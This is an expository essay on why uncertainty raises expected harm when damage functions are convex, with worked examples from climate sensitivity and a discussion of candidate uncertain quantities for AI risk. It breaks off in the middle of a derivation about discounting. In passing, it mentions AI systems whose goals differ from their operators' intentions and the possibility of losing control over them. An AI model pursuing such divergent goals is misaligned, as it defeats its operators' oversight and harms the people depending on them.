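# When uncertainty raises expected harm: convex damages in climate change and AI

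## The claim and the terms it uses

Convex damages are harms that grow at an increasing rate as their cause increases. When damages are convex, greater uncertainty about the size of the cause raises the expected harm, even if the average estimate of the cause stays the same. Climate researchers use this result to argue that uncertainty about how far the planet will warm is a reason for more concern about emissions. *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) sets out the argument at length. Artificial intelligence could also do harm on a large scale, and its future is at least as hard to foresee. Whether the same reasoning applies to AI depends on how its harms grow as their cause increases.

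Suppose the planet will certainly warm by 3 degrees. Now suppose instead that it has an equal chance of warming by 2 degrees or 4. The average warming is 3 degrees in both cases. Whether the second case is worse depends on how harm rises with warming. The table shows the result for three simple rules.

| Harm equals | Harm at 2 degrees | Harm at 3 degrees | Harm at 4 degrees | Average harm if warming is 2 or 4 |
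|---|---|---|---|---|
| the square of warming | 4 | 9 | 16 | 10 |
| warming itself | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| the square root of warming | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.71 |

Each rule in the first column is a *damage function*, which gives the size of the harm for each value of an uncertain quantity. The last column gives the *expected harm*, the average of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability. The expected harm need not be one that can occur. Under the squared rule it is 10, but the actual harm will be either 4 or 16. The gamble raises expected harm from 9 to 10 under the squared rule, leaves it unchanged under the proportional rule, and lowers it slightly, from 1.73 to 1.71, under the square-root rule.

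Under the squared rule, going from 3 degrees to 4 adds 7 units of harm, while going from 3 to 2 removes only 5. An even chance of each therefore raises average harm by half the difference, which is 1. Economists call the extra harm from one more unit of the quantity the *marginal damage*. A damage function is *convex* when marginal damage never falls as the quantity grows, so its curve bends upward or stays straight. It is *concave* when marginal damage never rises, so its curve bends downward or stays straight. The square root is concave. Its fourth degree adds 0.27 units of harm and its third adds 0.32, so the same gamble lowers average harm. A straight line is both convex and concave, and the gamble doesn't change its average harm because each degree adds the same amount.

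Convex and concave are easy to confuse. In *The costs of uncertainty* (2012), a defence of the argument, the climate scientist James Annan at first called the curve concave, until a reader pointed out the mistake. Annan's example uses a curve based on the work of the economist William Nordhaus, in which the loss, as a percentage of world output, is 0.284 times the square of the warming in degrees. A certain 3 degrees then costs 2.6%. An even chance of 2 or 4 degrees costs 2.8% on average, 1 or 5 degrees costs 3.7%, and 0 or 6 degrees costs 5.1%, roughly double the loss from a certain 3 degrees. The extra loss grows with the square of the distance from the average.

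Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty*, use the same gamble and call an even chance of 2 or 4 degrees "far worse" than a sure 3. Under the squared rule, the gamble is as bad as a sure 3.16 degrees, which is worse than 3 but not far worse. Calling it "far worse" would require a steeper damage curve or a wider gap between the two temperatures.

Replacing 3 with an even chance of 2 or 4 is an example of a *mean-preserving spread*, a change that spreads out the possible values without changing their average. It need not widen the range of values. Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser, in *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty*, start with warming of 1, 2 or 3 degrees, with chances of 20%, 60% and 20%. They then move some of the probability out of the middle, so that 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 degrees each have a 20% chance. The range and average stay the same, but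 if harm is the square of warming, expected harm rises from 4.4 to 4.5.

One commenter on Annan's post asked what real situation could increase uncertainty while leaving the average unchanged. Few could, and new evidence will usually change both. Holding the average fixed separates the two effects. Under the squared rule, an even chance of 1.8 or 3.8 degrees has a lower average than a certain 3 degrees and also a lower expected harm, 8.84 against 9. Widening the gamble to 1.3 or 4.3 degrees keeps the average at 2.8 but raises expected harm to 10.09. The argument from convexity covers only the part of the change that comes from the widening.

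Another critic, quoted in the same discussion, called the claim mathematically false because the average of a cost and the spread of that cost can vary independently. They can, but the claim concerns the spread of *warming*, which the damage function ties to the average cost. The two spreads are easy to confuse, in AI as much as in climate. Insurers, for example, dislike variable losses because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, explains, they must hold more capital when losses vary more, even if the expected loss is the same. That cost comes from spread in the harm itself. The argument from convexity doesn't depend on an aversion to variable losses, so it applies even to someone who cares only about the average harm.

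### The climate case and the AI case

In the climate case the uncertain quantity is usually *climate sensitivity*, the long-run warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air would cause. Svante Arrhenius first calculated it, in 1896, as 5 to 6 degrees. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees. As Wagner and Zeckhauser recount, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, still gave that range as "likely" in 2013, meaning a probability above 66%. It has narrowed the range since. Climate sensitivity is one link in a chain that runs from economic activity to emissions, concentrations, temperatures, physical effects and finally losses, and every link is uncertain. The usual calculation assumes that carbon dioxide doubles, so that eventual warming equals climate sensitivity, and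 then applies a damage function to the result. The argument then has a quantity in degrees, a rough distribution over its values, and a curve from degrees to losses. The curve is the weakest of these because it has to extend to temperatures for which there is no historical record, and Wagner and Zeckhauser call such extensions speculative.

For AI, researchers have not agreed on a quantity to use in place of climate sensitivity. One candidate is *capability*, the difficulty and length of the tasks an AI system can complete. More capable systems can plausibly do more damage, and nobody knows how capable the systems of the next decade will be. But capability has no single natural unit, and it does not directly measure harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, stress that scores on capability tests are inputs to an estimate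 of risk, and that analyses built on them often leave out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how the harm comes about. A damage function for capability would have to account for these factors.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is a first attempt to estimate how harm changes with AI capability. It contains nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack and estimates the yearly harm from each at three levels of capability: a baseline, the state of the art, and a "saturated" level. In nearly every model, the spread of estimated harm widens as capability rises. This spread reflects uncertainty about harm at a given capability, so it doesn't show how uncertainty about capability itself would affect expected harm. The three levels also don't establish whether harm is convex in capability, because that requires knowing how far apart the levels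 are.

The other candidate is *misalignment*, the gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* covers, among other dangers, a loss of control over advanced systems whose goals differ from their operators' intentions. There is no accepted way to measure misalignment, although it seems natural to call a system slightly or badly misaligned, which suggests a scale.

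Capability and misalignment also act together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, describes dangerous capabilities as causing mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or ordinary failures. The harm a very capable system does depends on who uses it and what it pursues. A curve relating harm to capability alone therefore holds misalignment and misuse fixed, as the climate calculation holds carbon dioxide at double its old level. But we know far less about what values to choose for misalignment and misuse.

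The word *risk* causes confusion in both fields. In *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for regulating AI, it means the expected size of the harm from a system's behaviour over a set period, which is the expected harm in the table above. In parts of economics it means variability. The claim that uncertainty raises risk can be false under the first meaning but is true almost by definition under the second.

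### Three things people call uncertainty

The word *uncertainty* covers at least three different conditions, and the example of 2, 3 and 4 degrees illustrates only one of them.

In the climate argument, uncertainty means that a quantity such as future warming could take any of a wide range of values, each with a probability. The economist Frank Knight, whose 1921 distinction many later writers follow, called this condition risk. He kept the word uncertainty for cases in which the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. The theorem behind the climate argument applies to a range of values with probabilities, so in Knight's terms the argument is about risk, though it is usually described as being about uncertainty.

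Uncertainty can also be about a probability, when people disagree or cannot decide how likely an event is. Public debate about AI often takes this form, with people comparing figures for p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* gives 33% as its author's probability of extinction from AI and refers to a survey putting the median AI researcher's at 5 to 10%. Unlike degrees of warming, these figures don't measure a quantity that damages could be plotted against, so no one can check whether the damage curve is convex until someone says what the uncertain quantity is.

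Wagner and Zeckhauser use "ignorance" for situations in which people cannot even list the possibilities. They illustrate it with the stock market. The Dow Jones index may rise or fall by half, but it will not turn purple. Investors would be ignorant in this sense if the index could do something like that, which nobody had thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think that people are ignorant in this way about advanced AI. Many of its possible harms have never occurred and no analyst has yet imagined them, so there is no complete list of events to assign probabilities to. They contrast AI with climate, medicine and workplace safety, where most of the possible harms are familiar and established models describe how often they happen.

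Wagner and Zeckhauser would reject the contrast, at least for climate, because they place climate sensitivity itself among the unknown unknowns. Yet both their calculation with 2, 3 and 4 degrees and the smooth probability curve they fit to the IPCC's range assume known odds for warming. Ignorance may well be a reason for more caution, but the calculation that raises expected harm from 9 to 10 doesn't show this, since it uses a complete list of outcomes and a probability for each.

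The Astral Codex Ten essay criticizes what it calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the argument that because nobody has any idea how AI will go, it will be fine. It is responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that no one can foresee the effects of a radical technology and that extinction is one distant possibility among many. The essay is right that ignorance is no reason for reassurance, but ignorance alone doesn't show that expected harm is higher either. The climate argument applies only once someone has specified a quantity with a spread of values and a damage function. Cowen writes about unforeseeable futures and the essay answers with a probability, but neither specifies these.

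Whether uncertainty raises expected harm depends on whether harm is convex, in which quantity, and over what range of that quantity. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), for example, uses an economic model to prove that the expected loss from a crisis is convex in a society's "cognitive leverage", the model's measure of how heavily people rely on AI, near a threshold at which the society becomes fragile. The proof depends on the model's assumptions and does not establish the shape of the curve far from the threshold. Because the quantity is reliance, the result also gives no support to the idea that uncertainty about how capable AI will become raises expected harm.

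## Why convexity is the exact condition

Squared damages, with an even chance of 2 or 4 degrees in place of a certain 3, are one case of a general result. If a damage function is convex, no mean-preserving spread can lower expected harm, and if it isn't, at least one does. Without convexity, a particular increase in uncertainty may still raise expected harm, but each case has to be checked separately.

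### Noise that averages zero

Let X be the uncertain quantity before the change and Y the quantity after it. Y is a mean-preserving spread of X if Y has the same distribution as X + Z, where Z is random noise that averages zero given any value of X. In symbols, E[Z | X = x] = 0 for every x, where E means the average and the bar means "given that". *Stochastic Dominance*, a chapter of lecture notes from MIT, describes a person who receives X and then faces a fair gamble, whatever the value of X.

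When X is 3 degrees for certain, Z is +1 or −1 with equal chances. In the example of Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser, X is warming of 1, 2 or 3 degrees, with chances of 20%, 60% and 20%. Z is −0.5, 0 or +0.5 with equal chances when X is 2, and zero otherwise.

It isn't enough for Z to average zero overall. Suppose warming is 1 or 5 degrees with equal chances, and Z is +1 when warming is 1 and −1 when it is 5. Z averages zero, but X + Z is 2 or 4, so adding Z narrows the range. It also isn't enough for Z to be uncorrelated with X. Suppose warming is 2, 3 or 4 degrees with equal chances, and Z is −0.4 at 2, +0.8 at 3 and −0.4 at 4. This Z averages zero and is uncorrelated with X. X + Z is 1.6, 3.8 or 3.6, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.99, up from 0.67 for X. But the highest possible value drops from 4 to 3.8, so a harm that begins only above 3.8 degrees becomes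 impossible. Early drafts of *Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970), the paper that introduced the idea to economics, described the condition as a lack of correlation, until Arthur Goldberger pointed out that it is stronger.

The words "the same distribution as" also matter, because they require only that some suitable Z exists, not that the uncertainty actually arose by adding it. For example, an even chance of 1 or 5 degrees is a mean-preserving spread of an even chance of 2 or 4. Pushing each value outward by a degree doesn't show this, because Z is then always −1 when X is 2, rather than averaging zero. A different Z does. If X is 2, it moves to 1 with probability 3/4 and to 5 with probability 1/4, which averages 2. If X is 4, it moves to 1 with probability 1/4 and to 5 with probability 3/4, which averages 4. The outcome is again 1 or 5 with equal chances.

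### Tails and risk aversion

Rothschild and Stiglitz compared four plausible definitions of when a random quantity Y is "more variable" than another, X: Y is X plus noise, every risk-averse person prefers X to Y, Y has the same average as X but more weight in its tails, or Y has a larger variance than X. They proved that the first three definitions are equivalent to one another but not to the fourth.

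A risk-averse person minds a given loss more the poorer they already are, so their utility is a concave function of wealth. Turning a concave curve upside down makes it convex. "Every risk-averse person likes X at least as much as Y" therefore translates into "every convex damage function gives at least as much expected harm under Y as under X". This condition also forces X and Y to have the same average, because a straight line is convex whether it slopes up or down. If Y is at least as bad as X both when harm equals x and when harm equals minus x, the two averages must be equal. Aversion to the harm itself can add curvature beyond that of the damage function, but the convexity argument doesn't need it.

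The expected excess above a threshold t is the average amount by which a quantity exceeds t, counting zero when it falls short. Y has more weight in the tails than X if the two have the same average and Y's expected excess is at least as great for every t. Rothschild and Stiglitz wrote the condition in terms of areas under cumulative probability curves, which is equivalent when the averages are equal. In insurance, the expected excess is the expected cost of a policy that pays all losses beyond a deductible of t. *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (2026) points out that actuaries use a closely related comparison, the stop-loss order, which also lets the average rise.

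In Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser's example, the spread raises the expected excess above 2 degrees from 0.2 to 0.3. The expected excess stays at 0.6 above 1.5 degrees and at 0.1 above 2.5 degrees. It changes only for thresholds between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees.

If Y is X plus noise, every convex damage function gives at least as much expected harm under Y. This follows from Jensen's inequality in two lines. The expected excess above any threshold t is then also at least as large under Y, because the excess is itself a convex function, flat up to t and rising after it. Proving that the condition on excesses implies the noise condition is harder, because the noise has to be constructed, and the original proof contains a mistake in that construction.

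Rothschild and Stiglitz built Y out of X by repeated moves, each of which takes probability from two points in the middle and carries it to two points further out. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992), in *Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread*, noticed that one step wrongly assumes a strict inequality between two points that may coincide. This error excludes the simplest gamble, which starts from a certain outcome. If warming is certain to be 3 degrees, all the probability is at one point, so a move can't take it from two separate points. Rasmusen and Petrakis replaced the two-point move with a three-point move, which takes probability from one point and carries it to both sides.

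Rothschild agreed in a letter that the proof had a "glitch". Rasmusen (2019) prints the letter in *The Story of "Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread"* and recalls that the *Journal of Economic Theory*, which had published the 1970 paper, rejected the note, saying it didn't publish corrections. Five years after the note appeared in a conference volume, the journal published a different correction, by Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in a comment on *Increasing Risk*.

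The repair by Rasmusen and Petrakis was also flawed, because it claimed that three-point and four-point moves are interchangeable. Every four-point move breaks down into three-point moves, but Rajat Deb and Tae Kun Seo showed in 2011 that the reverse can fail. Abe (2024) sorts out this history in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*. The 1970 lemma is false as originally stated, but the equivalence of noise, tails and risk aversion is true, and three-point moves are enough to prove it.

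Abe's own proof is a step-by-step procedure. Each step takes the lowest value that still needs more probability, the next value above it that has too much, and the next value above that one that needs more. It then moves probability from the middle value to the outer two, in proportions that keep the average fixed, until one of the three has the right amount. To turn an even chance of 2 or 4 into an even chance of 1 or 5, the first step moves all the probability at 2, sending three quarters of it to 1 and a quarter to 5. The second step moves all the probability at 4 in the opposite proportions, and the result is the noise described earlier.

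Rothschild and Stiglitz proved the equivalence only for quantities within a bounded range. Volker Strassen had published a more general theorem in 1965, and Guan, Huang and Wang (2024) state the result for any quantities with finite averages in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*. Very fat tails can make an average infinite, and then "keeping the average fixed" has no meaning. *Martingale representations without finite or well-defined mean* (2026) still extends the noise description to such cases.

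### The proof in both directions

Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906, concerns a single uncertain quantity. Let D be a convex damage function, so that D(x) is the harm at x. Then

E[D(X)] ≥ D(E[X]).

When the damage curve D is convex, the average harm is at least the harm at the average value of X. Convexity guarantees that some straight line touches the curve at the average of X and never rises above it. The line's average height over the values of X equals its height at the average, which is D(E[X]). The curve is never below the line, so the average harm, E[D(X)], is at least D(E[X]).

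With the squared rule and an average of 3 degrees, the tangent line at the average is 6x − 9. Its height is 3 at 2 degrees and 15 at 4 degrees, which average 9. The curve's heights there are 4 and 16, each one unit higher, so they average 10.

For a concave function the inequality reverses. The biology paper *Performance in a variable world* describes an animal whose body is at 21°C for half the day and 31°C for the other half. Because the animal's performance is concave in temperature over that range, it performs worse on average than it would at a constant 26°C.

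Jensen's inequality compares an uncertain quantity with a certain one. Extending it to a comparison between two uncertain quantities takes one more step, averaging twice. Suppose Y is a mean-preserving spread of X, and fix a value x of X. Given that value, x + Z is uncertain with average x, so Jensen's inequality gives

E[D(x + Z) | X = x] ≥ D(x).

This holds for every x, so it also holds on average over the values of X, which gives E[D(Y)] ≥ E[D(X)]. The rise in expected harm is the average of the rises at each value of X. In the example of Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser, warming is 2 degrees with a probability of 60%. The noise spreads this evenly across 1.5, 2 and 2.5 degrees, whose squares average 4.17, or 0.17 more than the square of 2. Expected harm therefore rises by 60% of 0.17, or 0.1. If D is straight wherever the noise acts, expected harm stays the same, so the theorem guarantees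 only that it won't fall.

This argument uses only the noise definition, so the mistake in the 1970 lemma never threatened it.

For the other direction, suppose D is not convex. Then there are two points a and b, with a point m between them, such that D(m) is greater than the height at m of the straight line joining the curve at a to the curve at b. Let X be m for certain, and let Y be a or b, with probabilities that make its average m. The expected harm under Y is the height of that line at m, which is less than D(m), the expected harm under X. This spread lowers expected harm, so the general claim fails when D is not convex.

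Suppose harm equals the square of warming up to 4 degrees and then stays at 16 because nothing is left to damage. A certain 4 degrees causes a harm of 16. An even chance of 3 or 5 degrees causes a harm of 9 or 16, an average of 12.5, so more uncertainty lowers expected harm. But with the same function, replacing a certain 3 degrees with an even chance of 2 or 4 raises expected harm from 9 to 10, because the curve is convex between 2 and 4 degrees.

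An even chance of 1 or 5 degrees is a mean-preserving spread of an even chance of 2 or 4, and its expected harm is (1 + 16)/2, or 8.5. So as uncertainty grows around a fixed average of 3 degrees, expected harm rises from 9 to 10 and then falls to 8.5. Rothschild and Stiglitz remark that for any smooth function that is neither convex nor concave, there is a sequence of increasingly spread-out distributions along which the function's average rises and then falls. Harm that jumps at a threshold behaves the same way.

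Showing that one gamble raises expected harm does not prove that damages are convex or that uncertainty is bad in general, though people who rely on the convexity argument sometimes draw these conclusions. Under the capped rule, a gamble between 2 and 4 degrees raises expected harm, but a gamble between 1 and 5 degrees does not.

### How much a spread adds

For each threshold t, let g(t) be the amount by which the spread raises the expected excess above t. For a mean-preserving spread, g(t) is never negative. Integrating by parts twice, as *Stochastic Dominance* does for utility, gives an exact formula:

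E[D(Y)] − E[D(X)] = ∫ D″(t) g(t) dt.

Here D″(t), the curvature of the damage function, is the rate at which marginal damage changes at t. The formula multiplies the curvature at each threshold by the extra excess at that threshold and adds up the products. If the curvature is never negative, the total can't be negative.

The formula works because convex functions are built from excesses above thresholds. *New Methods in the Classical Economics of Uncertainty* (Gollier and Kimball, 2017) explains that every increasing concave utility function is a weighted mixture of "angles", which rise in a straight line up to some point and are flat afterwards. For harm, the angles are flat first and rise afterwards, and each is weighted by the damage function's curvature at the point where the angle bends. To check a claim about all increasing convex damage functions, we only need to check it for the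 angles.

In the example with warming of 1, 2 and 3 degrees, g rises in a straight line from 0 at 1.5 degrees to 0.1 at 2, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 2.5. The area of this triangle is 0.05. The squared rule has a curvature of 2 everywhere, so the rise is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, as found before.

The capped rule has the same curvature of 2 below 4 degrees. At 4 its slope drops from 8 to 0, which counts as a curvature of −8 at that point. The gamble on 2 or 4 adds no excess at a threshold of 4, so the drop has no effect and the change is +1. The gamble on 1 or 5 adds 0.5 at that threshold, so the cap subtracts 8 × 0.5 = 4 from the 3.5 contributed by the upward-curving part, and the net change is −0.5. The effect of a spread depends on the damage function's curvature where the spread adds excess, weighted by how much it adds. A damage function can therefore bend downward in places and still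 give more expected harm under a spread that adds most of its excess elsewhere.

A useful approximation follows. Under the squared rule, expected harm rises by exactly as much as the variance, so the area under g must be half the rise in variance. If the curvature of some other damage function is nearly constant over the range of the spread, the formula becomes roughly that curvature times the same area. Starting from a certain value μ,

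E[D(X)] ≈ D(μ) + ½ D″(μ) Var(X).

The extra harm from uncertainty is about half the curvature times the variance. In Annan's example, the two values were equally likely, so the variance was the square of their distance from the average, and the extra loss grew in proportion to it.

The approximation can be very inaccurate when the curvature changes a lot over the range. Suppose harm is the cube of warming, and warming is 2 degrees with probability 80% and 7 degrees with probability 20%. The average is 3 and the variance is 4. The curvature at 3 is 18, so the approximation gives 27 + ½ × 18 × 4 = 63. The true expected harm is 75. The approximation is 12 too low because the upper tail reaches 7 degrees, where the cube curves much more steeply than it does at 3.

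### Why variance is not enough

A mean-preserving spread never lowers the variance, because squared distance from the average is a convex function. But a distribution can have a larger variance than another without being a mean-preserving spread of it, so we can't conclude from the approximation that the distribution with the larger variance is more harmful whenever damages are convex.

Measure some quantity from its average, so that the average is 0, and suppose harm is the excess above 5. That damage function is convex. Compare two distributions:

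| | Possible values | Variance | Expected excess above 0 | Expected harm (excess above 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −2 or +2, with probability 0.5 each | 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Y | 0 with probability 0.97; −10 or +10 with probability 0.015 each | 3 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

X has the larger variance but no expected harm, because it never exceeds 2, while Y has an expected harm of 0.015 × 5 = 0.075. The approximation fails here because the damage function is flat around 0, so half its curvature times the variance is zero for both distributions.

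Neither distribution is a spread of the other. X has more expected excess above 0 and Y has more above 5, so which is worse depends on the damage function. The squared rule ranks X as worse, giving 4 for X and 3 for Y. Rothschild and Stiglitz stress that their ordering is partial for this reason. Two distributions with the same average need not be comparable, and when they aren't, some pair of risk-averse people will disagree about them. Variance ranks every pair, even when the order depends on the damage function. Rothschild and Stiglitz also show that ranking by variance always agrees with expected utility only when the utility function is quadratic, which for harm means the squared rule and other quadratic damage functions.

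Variance does suffice for some special families of distributions. Guan and colleagues note that the normal distribution, or bell curve, is one. Of two normal distributions with the same average, the one with more variance is always a mean-preserving spread of the other. More generally, variance suffices when one distribution is a stretched copy of the other about the same average. The economist James Tobin defended the use of variance on similar grounds, and Rothschild and Stiglitz replied that these restrictions on the distributions were very severe.

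Such cases matter in practice because new evidence often changes the shape of a forecast as well as its width. Someone who moves from forecast X to forecast Y becomes almost certain of the ordinary outcome but now thinks an extreme one is possible. Uncertainty, measured by variance, has fallen, but expected harm may have risen, depending on how much of the harm lies in the extremes.

### Holding the median or the most likely value fixed

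The theorem keeps the average fixed. Forecasters often give a best estimate instead, which may be the mode (the most likely value) or the median (the value that is as likely to be too high as too low). For a symmetric distribution with a single peak, all three coincide. For a right-skewed distribution, which has a longer tail upward than downward, they usually differ, and the average is typically the highest. Widening such a distribution while keeping its median or mode fixed therefore raises the average.

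Suppose warming is 2, 3 or 4 degrees with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. The average, the median and the most likely value are all 3. If the possible values become 1.5, 3 and 6 with the same chances, the median and the most likely value are still 3, but the average rises to 3.45. The last column of the table shifts all the new values down by 0.45, which brings the average back to 3 and keeps the wider spread.

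| Harm equals | Expected harm at 2, 3 or 4 | Expected harm at 1.5, 3 or 6 | Expected harm at 1.05, 2.55 or 5.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the square of warming | 9.60 | 15.08 | 12.17 |
| warming itself | 3.00 | 3.45 | 3.00 |
| the square root of warming | 1.72 | 1.80 | 1.65 |

With the median and mode fixed, expected harm rises under all three rules, including the concave one. Under the proportional rule, the whole rise comes from the higher average because the rule has no curvature. Under the squared rule, a little over half of the rise (2.90 out of 5.48) comes from the higher average and the rest from convexity. Only the last column tests the convexity argument, and its results differ across the three rules as the theorem predicts.

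The effect can be large for smooth distributions. In the lognormal distribution, a common choice for right-skewed quantities, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The quantity's average is its median times e^(σ²/2), or its mode times e^(3σ²/2). If the median stays at 3 degrees while σ rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, the average rises from 3.06 to 3.25 to 3.59. If the most likely value stays at 3 instead, the average rises from 3.19 to 3.81 to 5.15. In the last case, even a person who thinks harm is proportional to warming should expect 72% more harm than the most likely warming would cause.

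Someone whose best estimate stays fixed while the mean of their distribution rises would be right to worry more, but not for the reason Jensen's inequality gives. Anyone who argues from a fixed best estimate has to specify whether it is a mean, a median or a mode. Otherwise they may attribute to convexity a rise in expected harm that comes from a higher mean.

One result covers both effects when harm never falls as the quantity rises. Guan and colleagues prove that expected harm then rises or stays the same, for every convex damage function of this kind, if for every level of X the noise averages at least zero over the cases at or above that level. The noise may push upward on average, and it may even be negative on average at particular values of X if the noise at higher values offsets this.

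With a left-skewed distribution, the average falls instead. If the values 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 3 and 4.5, with the same chances of 30%, 40% and 30%, the median and the most likely value are again unchanged, but the average falls from 3 to 2.55. Proportional harm falls with it. Harm under the squared rule rises only from 9.60 to 9.68, because the lower average cancels almost all of the increase due to convexity.

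## The climate argument: a wider range of warming means more expected damage

Opponents of cutting emissions often cite uncertainty about the climate as a reason to wait. Lewandowsky and colleagues distinguish people who dwell on the chance that warming will be milder than expected from people who consider the uncertainty too unmanageable for science to guide policy. In a 2014 paper, they respond to the first group. They assume that carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level, keep the average estimate of climate sensitivity at 3 degrees, and examine how expected damage changes as the spread around that average grows.

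The paper examines the direction of the change but makes no claim about its size, because the size depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists mark down future costs. A loss of $1 million in 300 years is worth about $50,000 today at a rate of 1% and less than 50 cents at 5%.

### Widening the range around 3 degrees

The authors simulated climate sensitivity by drawing 10,000 random values from each of four lognormal distributions. All four have an average of 3 degrees, but their standard deviations range from 0.5 to 2.5. The authors chose the lognormal because it can't fall below zero and has a long upper tail, as most estimates of climate sensitivity do. They don't claim that it is the true shape.

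Each wider distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the narrower ones, because multiplying a lognormal quantity by an independent lognormal factor that averages 1 gives another lognormal with the same average and a larger spread. The multiplication leaves every original value unchanged on average, so the noise condition holds. The theorem therefore applies to these four distributions with any convex damage function.

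The table compares the paper's probabilities with those from the lognormal formula. The last column gives the exact expected harm when harm equals the square of warming.

| Standard deviation | Below 2 degrees, paper | Below 2 degrees, formula | Above 5 degrees, paper | Above 5 degrees, formula | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.06% | 0.08% | 9.25 |
| 1.0 | 4.4% | 13.9% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 10.00 |
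| 1.5 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 9.4% | 11.25 |
| 2.5 | 42.5% | 42.3% | 14.5% | 14.3% | 15.25 |

Most of the differences are no larger than expected from random draws. The exception is the chance of staying below 2 degrees in the second row, which is .044 in the paper but about .14 by the formula. The same .044 appears in the paper's column for warming above 5 degrees, so the lower figure is probably a copying error. It doesn't affect the damage results.

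Under the squared rule, expected harm is the square of the average warming plus the variance. It rises from 9.25 (9 + 0.25) for the narrowest distribution to 15.25 (9 + 6.25) for the widest, an increase of 65%. The simulation gave 9.27 and 14.83. The second figure is low because the values drawn had an average of 2.98 and a standard deviation of 2.44, instead of 3 and 2.5.

Lewandowsky and colleagues also report that the fivefold increase in the standard deviation makes warming above 5 degrees nearly 250 times as likely. That ratio is imprecise because its denominator comes from about six draws out of 10,000. The formula gives about 190.

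Widening the distribution also makes mild outcomes much more likely. In the widest case, warming has a 42% chance of staying below 2 degrees, a limit often regarded as safe. The paper argues that ignoring the upper tail would still be unwise because of the shape of the damage curve. Under the squared rule, the outcomes below 2 degrees contribute only 5% of the expected harm in this case, while the 14% of outcomes above 5 degrees contribute 65%.

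The squared rule is only an illustration. The paper also quotes a curve from Nordhaus in which the loss, as a share of world output, is 0.0035 times the square of warming minus 0.0045 times warming. With this curve, the expected loss more than doubles, from 1.9% of output to 4.0%. The curvature is constant, as it is under the squared rule, but the subtracted term makes the proportional increase larger. That term is the same for every distribution with an average of 3 degrees, so it lowers both expected losses by the same amount.

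Other sources of uncertainty can add to the effect. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite a 2003 estimate in which the standard deviation of warming by 2100 is 0.69 degrees from uncertainty about the climate alone and 1.18 degrees when uncertainty about emissions is included. If damage grows with the square of warming and average warming stays the same, the smaller spread adds 0.48 units of expected harm and the larger adds 1.39. They also extend their argument to disagreement among experts, but that is uncertainty about a probability and needs separate treatment.

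### Can discounting undo the result?

Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that a high discount rate can't cancel the extra harm from high climate sensitivity, even though much of that harm would come in the distant future. Other things equal, a more sensitive climate warms faster, so the larger damages also come sooner. A high enough discount rate can make a $100 million loss count for less today than an $80 million loss, but only if the $100 million loss comes later.

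The paper acknowledges in a footnote that a more sensitive climate takes longer to reach its final temperature. Roe and Bauman (2012), in *Climate sensitivity*, had already based their reply to economists worried about extreme sensitivities on this point. The deep ocean absorbs much heat before the surface finishes warming, and the feedbacks that make a climate sensitive also make it slow to settle. In a simple model, the adjustment time rises with the square of climate sensitivity, so if a planet with a sensitivity of 1.5 degrees takes 50 years to reach 63% of its eventual warming, one with a sensitivity of 15 degrees takes 5,000 years.

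Roe and Bauman combined a simple ocean model with an economy growing at 2% a year and a discount rate of 6%. They calculated what share of its consumption society should give up to avoid the damage from a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide. The share was below 1%, even with a steep damage curve on which 6 degrees of warming halves consumption. In a more realistic scenario, with emissions growing through this century, it was 0.3% with a quadratic curve and about 40% with the steep one. They attribute the 40% to the amount of carbon dioxide and the damage curve, because extreme climate sensitivities don't have their full effect within the period that matters to the calculation.

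In both papers, a more sensitive planet is hotter at every date and further from its final temperature. But the argument about $100 million and $80 million shows only that discounted damage *increases* with climate sensitivity. For a mean-preserving spread to raise expected damage, discounted damage must be *convex* in climate sensitivity, and it can increase without being convex.

The simplest model of a warming planet treats the ocean as a single layer. After a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, warming at time t is

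T(t) = S(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where S is climate sensitivity and τ is the adjustment time, which in this model is proportional to S. Consider the date at which a planet with a sensitivity of 3 degrees has covered 63% of its warming. It has warmed by 1.90 degrees, against 1.55 for a planet with a sensitivity of 2 and 2.11 for one with a sensitivity of 4. The more sensitive planet is always hotter, but the gap between 3 and 4 is smaller than the gap between 2 and 3. Under the squared rule, a certain sensitivity of 3 gives a harm of 3.60 at that date and an even chance of 2 or 4 gives 3.43. Uncertainty about sensitivity has lowered expected harm. By the time the middle planet has been warming for three adjustment times, the order has switched, with 8.13 for the certain case and 8.36 for the gamble.

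A discount rate gives more weight to the earlier dates. Adding up the squared warming over all time, with a discount rate r, gives a total proportional to

x² / ((x + 1)(x + 2)), where x = rτ.

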